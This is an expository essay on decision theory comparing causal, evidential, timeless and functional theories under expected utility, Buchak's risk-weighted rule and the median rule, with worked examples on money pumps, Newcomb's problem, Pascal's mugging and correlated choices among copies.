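A timeless decision theorist gets the same figures as an evidential one. Each theorist gives the same advice in both columns, so replacing the average with squared weights doesn't settle the dispute about probabilities. Choosing a theory doesn't settle how cautious to be either, because any of the three sets of probabilities can go into either formula.

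An extreme attitude to risk can still change what a theory recommends. Someone who cares only about the worst outcome will take both boxes even if she uses the evidential probabilities, because one-boxing carries a 1% chance of leaving her with nothing. A causal decision theorist also takes both boxes, but her reason is that she can't affect their contents.

### Exploiting someone who violates independence

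The best-known defence of the axioms is that people who violate them are open to money pumps. Traders can exploit people with circular preferences in this way, as well as people who ignore very small probabilities.

A money pump against the Allais pattern exploits the woman's changing attitude to G, the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With squared weights, G is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers it to $1 million. But she prefers a sure $1 million to the three-way gamble.

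Suppose she starts with the three-way gamble. Before anyone draws the number, she pays a trader $1 to exchange it for the sure million. If the number is 11 or less, he tells her so, but not which number it is. She would now rather have G than $1 million, so she pays another $1 to swap. She now has the same prizes as in her original gamble, but has paid $2. If the number is above 11, she gets the $1 million she would have had anyway, less $1.

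Looking ahead would save her from this pump, but it can also cost her money. Suppose she has the sure million, along with a free right to swap it for G if she hears that the number is 11 or less. She knows she would use this right, which would in effect give her the three-way gamble, so she pays $1 to cancel it. She could have kept the full million by not using the right. The causal decision theorist who paid $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale had the same problem.

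For the same reason, she would refuse free information. If she chooses now between the sure million and the three-way gamble, she will take the million, which is worth 1 to her. If she first hears whether the number is above 11, she will choose the gamble whenever her choice matters, so the whole prospect is worth only 0.9901 to her now.

Someone with the Allais pattern who prefers $1 million to G has a similar problem with the other choice. She pays to exchange the 11% chance for the 10% chance. If the number turns out to be 11 or less, she pays again to swap G for $1 million.

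Gustafsson writes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the usual defence of independence is that people who violate it will have to act against their own preferences in some series of choices. He adds that independence has several versions, which need different assumptions and support expected utility theory to different degrees. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives money-pump arguments that he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and one version of independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

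### Keeping to a plan

The woman could instead be *resolute*, choosing the plan that looks best at the start and carrying it out. Her best plan is to keep the sure million whatever she hears. If she follows it, she has no reason to pay to cancel the right to swap. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, and also questions whether being exploitable proves someone irrational.

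The drawback of being resolute is that once the woman hears that the number is 11 or less, she has to turn down a gamble she now prefers to $1 million. Her reason would be that she might have drawn a higher number, though she knows she didn't. The woman looking at the bomb is in a similar position if she follows the policy that was best before she looked.

Functional decision theorists accept that demand, so they have a principled reason to be resolute. If they average utilities, ranking policies in advance usually matters only when someone has predicted their response. With squared weights, it can matter even without a prediction, as it does here. A functional decision theorist who adopted Buchak's rule would keep the million and avoid the money pump.

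A causal or evidential decision theorist who decides one step at a time has no such defence. If she violates independence, she will sometimes pay for something she could have had free, unless she learns to follow plans she no longer wants to carry out. Either is a real drawback, but someone who cares strongly about guarantees might reasonably accept it.

### Regret as part of the outcome

Savage made the Allais choices himself when he first considered them. According to Stefánsson, he decided they were a mistake and changed his preferences to fit his theory. Other defenders of expected utility think the usual choices are reasonable but deny that they violate independence.

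They argue that we have described the outcomes too crudely. Someone who gets nothing from the three-way gamble also knows that she turned down a certain million, so her outcome is "nothing, with regret". Someone who gets nothing from the 10% chance would probably have got nothing anyway, so she has less to regret. The two outcomes can therefore have different utilities, which removes the algebraic contradiction.

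How much regret this requires depends on the other utilities. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 0.9 and 1, the three-way gamble has an expected utility of 0.901 before we count regret. The sure million is then better if regret lowers the utility of winning nothing by more than 0.1. But if they are worth 0, 1 and 2, regret must lower it by more than 9, which is nine times the utility she would gain from the first million.

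Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson generalised this idea in 2017. Using Jeffrey's framework, they let an agent's desires depend on what would have happened if she had chosen differently. She can then rank "I got nothing, and could have been sure of something" below "I got nothing, and couldn't have been sure of anything" while still maximising an average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two difficulties with redescribing outcomes. If we can always distinguish between outcomes that look the same, any preferences will satisfy the axioms, and the theory rules nothing out. James Dreier and others have therefore tried to say when such distinctions are legitimate. John Broome raised the second difficulty, that an agent may need preferences about impossible things. Independence applies to every mixture of outcomes, including a gamble that gives "nothing, with regret at refusing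 a certain million" to someone who never had the chance of a certain million.

Redescription also works only for people who care about regret or something similar. Suppose the woman knows she will forget the choice as soon as she makes it, and she still wants the sure million because it rules out the worst result. If she says each outcome would be equally good whichever gamble produced it, we can't add regret to her outcomes without misdescribing what she wants. Buchak's rule can represent her preferences as they are.

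## One bet offered to a thousand copies: the median rule

Houshalter also gives up independence, but proposes a simpler rule than Buchak's. According to *Against Expected Utility*, an agent should choose the policy with the best median outcome, rather than the best average. The agent then has at least an even chance of doing as well as the median or better, and at least an even chance of doing no better than it. Stuart Armstrong explores the same idea in *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015).

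The median rule avoids Pascal's mugging. If the woman pays, she almost certainly ends up $5 poorer, so her median outcome is $5 worse however much the stranger promises. Half of all St Petersburg games end on the first toss, so the median prize is between $2 and $4, although the mean is infinite.

The rule also needs only a ranking of outcomes. Under averaging, whether the walker should take her umbrella depended on the gaps between her utilities. Under the median rule, she should take it whatever the size of those gaps, because rain is 60% likely and her median outcome without an umbrella is getting wet. *Quantile Maximization*, a study of people who rank options by the median or some other percentile of utility, calls these two properties robustness and ordinality.

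### A 49% chance of death

The median rule ignores large risks as well as tiny ones. One commenter on Armstrong's essay imagines a button that kills you with probability 49% and otherwise gives you $5. If you press it, your median outcome is to be alive and $5 richer, so by the median rule you should press it.

Armstrong found a similar problem with seat belts. Suppose each journey without a seat belt carries a one in a million risk of a death that the belt would prevent, and a woman will make 400,000 journeys. If she never wears a seat belt, she has about a 33% chance of dying this way. Her median outcome is therefore to survive and avoid the small nuisance of buckling up, so under the median rule she should never wear one.

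Armstrong calls this result ridiculous, but blames it on considering seat belts in isolation. The woman also has to decide whether to smoke and whether to look before she crosses the road. Suppose she faces two million choices with the same small risk. If she took no precautions, she would have an 86% chance of dying, so death would be her median outcome. Under the median rule, she should therefore take precautions in about 1.3 million cases, which is enough to bring her chance of death just under 50%, but no more.

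He then adds injuries, which are more common than deaths. To keep her chance of any injury below 50%, the woman has to take many more precautions, which also make her much less likely to die. The commenter replies that under the rule she still has no reason to prefer a 49% chance of a light injury to a 49% chance of death, if the other 51% of outcomes are the same.

The commenter concedes that the rule works better when the good outcomes vary a lot. With a 49% chance of death, the woman's median outcome is among the worst 2% of the lives in which she survives, and she may give up a lot to avoid that. But if a house fire would put her in the worse half of outcomes even with a payout, insurance can't improve her median, so under the rule she shouldn't buy it. Armstrong answers that we should consider all her financial decisions together. That makes the rule less reckless overall, but gives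 her no reason to insure against a loss that would leave her in the worse half even if she is insured.

### Why the rule needs policies

The median rule leads to inconsistent choices when it is applied to one act at a time. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of reaching the second round of a game, and gets nothing if she fails. In the second round, she can take either $4 or a 60% chance of $10.

| Plan | Possible results, seen from the start | Median at the start | Median in the second round |
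|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $4 | 60% chance of $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Take the gamble | 36% chance of $10 | $0 | $10 |

At the start, she prefers the plan of taking the $4. If she reaches the second round, she prefers the gamble. Someone could charge her $1 at the start to remove the gamble, because paying would raise her median from $0 to $3. But she could have avoided the charge by sticking to her original plan.

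Houshalter's remedy is to choose a policy for all future decisions and keep to it. Armstrong describes this as a single "ultra-choice" among all the policies the agent could follow. The median rule violates continuity and independence, but Armstrong thinks independence matters mainly as protection against money pumps, which can't work on someone who makes only one choice.

Some commenters object that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions were about single choices. But if the woman in the game had started with a 90% chance of reaching the second round, planning to gamble would give her a 54% chance of $10, so she should gamble. Her choice in the second round therefore depends on how likely she was to be knocked out earlier, which still seems odd because that danger has passed.

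Choosing a policy brings the median closer to the mean. A woman who maximises her median gain would refuse a single $1 ticket with a 1% chance of $200, but she would buy 967 if she could decide in advance to buy any number up to a thousand. That is the smallest number with a median of ten wins, so her median gain is $1,033, compared with $1,000 for buying all thousand. Armstrong notes that the median never differs from the mean by more than one standard deviation, which usually becomes small relative to the total when someone makes many independent bets. She would also pay Pascal's mugger if she expected enough independent muggings. If each promise had one chance in a thousand trillion of being kept, she would need about 690 trillion muggings for an even chance that at least one was kept, and nobody could afford to pay $5 that many times.

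### Averaging several percentiles

A day after his first post, Armstrong suggested a compromise in *Mean of quantiles*. We divide the possible results, from worst to best, into n equally likely parts and average the n − 1 values at the boundaries. This gives the median when n is 2, and the average of the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile when n is 4.

An agent who uses four parts won't press the button, because a 49% chance of death makes death the lower quartile. She would press it if the chance were 24%. With more parts, she ignores only smaller risks, and the result approaches the mean if the mean exists. Armstrong points out that with enough parts, she pays Pascal's mugger.

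The choice of n therefore determines which risks are small enough to ignore. A commenter asked how we could tell a good compromise from a bad one, and Houshalter answered that the choice is somewhat subjective. Someone who wants to ignore the mugger but not the button can choose an n that does this, but that gives her no reason to think that risks just below her threshold don't matter.

### Newcomb's problem by the median

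Houshalter claims that an agent who follows the median rule will take one box in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing is the best policy, whereas a straightforward expected utility maximiser "doesn't care". We can test this by comparing the mean and the median under the same probabilities. In the table, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the causal decision theorist thinks the opaque box is 60% likely to be full.

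| What she evaluates | Mean: one box | Mean: both boxes | Median: one box | Median: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Acts, with evidential probabilities | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Acts, with causal probabilities | $600,000 | $601,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The mean and the median lead to the same choice in every row. Someone who ranks policies before the prediction takes one box under either rule, even if she is a causal decision theorist, because her policy causes the prediction. If she ranks acts by their causal probabilities, she takes both boxes under either rule, because doing so adds $1,000 to every possible result and so raises both the median and the mean by $1,000. Houshalter's agent takes one box because it ranks policies, not because it uses the median.

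### A thousand copies

Armstrong asks whether a large group of people who follow the median rule would together give up a lot to reduce a risk to everyone. He leaves the question open because it depends on how people should choose when others reason as they do. The following example, which is original to this report, shows that the answer can depend on whether the group's members use causal, evidential or timeless probabilities.

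A seller offers one ticket to each of a thousand exact copies of a woman. Each ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 200, independently of the others. The copies can't communicate, and each cares only about their combined gain or loss.

If the copies maximise the average, they should accept under all three theories. A causal decision theorist reasons that her ticket adds 1 to the expected total, whatever the others do. Evidential and timeless decision theorists compare an expected total of 1,000 from a thousand tickets with 0 from none.

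To apply the median rule, we need the median number of winning tickets. With a thousand tickets, the chance of nine or fewer wins is about 46% and the chance of ten or fewer is about 58%, so the median is ten. The median total is then 10 × 200 − 1,000 = 1,000. Evidential and timeless decision theorists accept the bet because this is more than 0.

A causal decision theorist holds the other copies' choices fixed. If the others accept, the median number of wins among their 999 tickets is also ten, so the median total without her ticket is 2,000 − 999 = 1,001.

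| | Other copies accept | Other copies refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 1,000 | −1 |
| She refuses | 1,001 | 0 |

Refusing is better by 1 in both columns. If she thinks the columns are equally likely, accepting still lowers her median from 0 to −1. She and her copies therefore all refuse and end up with nothing.

This table has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. The players in that game were selfish, but these copies all want exactly the same thing. They fail to get it because a single ticket almost never changes the median, although a thousand tickets change it a great deal.

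A single ticket can occasionally make a difference. It takes 69 tickets to have at least an even chance of a win, so if exactly 68 other copies accepted, hers would raise the median total from −68 to 131. But exact copies won't divide in that way. If the whole group had fewer than 69 members, evidential and timeless decision theorists would refuse too, because the group would have less than an even chance of a win even if everyone accepted.

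Ranking policies helped the causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help her here, because a policy she chooses after the copying causes only her own purchase. She would accept the bet if she could have chosen her policy before the copying, or if she were one person deciding whether to buy all thousand tickets, because her policy would then cause every purchase.

Buchak's rule with squared weights gives a different result. One more ticket is worth about 0.82 to a causal decision theorist if the other copies accept and −0.98 if they refuse, so she should do whatever she expects them to do.

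The example also depends on the copies sharing an aim and on the tickets being independent. If each copy cared only about her own winnings, the median result of accepting would be −1 on all three theories. If all the tickets won or lost together, the median total from a thousand purchases would be −1,000, and all three theories would recommend refusing.

### Correlated choices and attitudes to risk

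Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, makes a similar argument about the real world. He considers someone who can either save one person for certain or spin a roulette wheel that has a 1/37 chance of saving 38. The wheel saves slightly more people on average. A cautious person may still prefer to save the one, either because each additional life saved adds less to her utility or because she follows Buchak's rule.

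By the law of large numbers, many repetitions can change her answer. If her utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, a thousand spins are better than a thousand certain rescues. Wilkinson says a thousand spins are also enough with squared weights, but the calculation gives about 17,000.

According to Wilkinson, an evidential decision theorist faces repeated gambles of this kind whenever she makes a moral choice. The universe probably contains a vast number of people who reason somewhat as she does and face similar choices. If she spins the wheel, she learns that more of them spin theirs. Wilkinson assumes that distant lives matter as much as nearby ones and that the values of lives add up, so she has to consider all those spins together.

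She might use the tickle defence and say that she can already predict from her urge to spin what the others will do. Wilkinson answers that other people resemble her both in their urges and in how they respond to them, so her choice still gives her new information.

If the number of similar people is finite, the argument does not rule out some forms of caution. With certain exponential utility functions, for instance, an agent makes the same choice however often the gamble is repeated. Wilkinson's stronger conclusion requires infinitely many similar people, as several leading cosmological theories imply. He compares two infinite worlds by adding up the value within a region and letting the region grow. The option with the higher expected value is then certain to turn out better, so no one with a reasonable attitude to risk could favour the other.

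Wilkinson discusses expected utility and Buchak's rule, but his reasoning extends to the median. With n independent copies of a favourable bet, the mean total grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation only to the square root of n. The median stays within one standard deviation of the mean, so it must become positive when n is large enough. For the 1% ticket, this argument guarantees a positive median with about 400 copies, although 69 are enough.

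A timeless decision theorist has less reason to accept Wilkinson's conclusion, because she counts only people whose choices depend on the same computation as hers, not everyone whose choices correlate with hers. A causal decision theorist can reject it, since her choice doesn't affect distant strangers. Wilkinson leaves evidential decision theorists to decide what to give up, and says that anyone who finds it absurd to be indifferent to risk can treat his argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.
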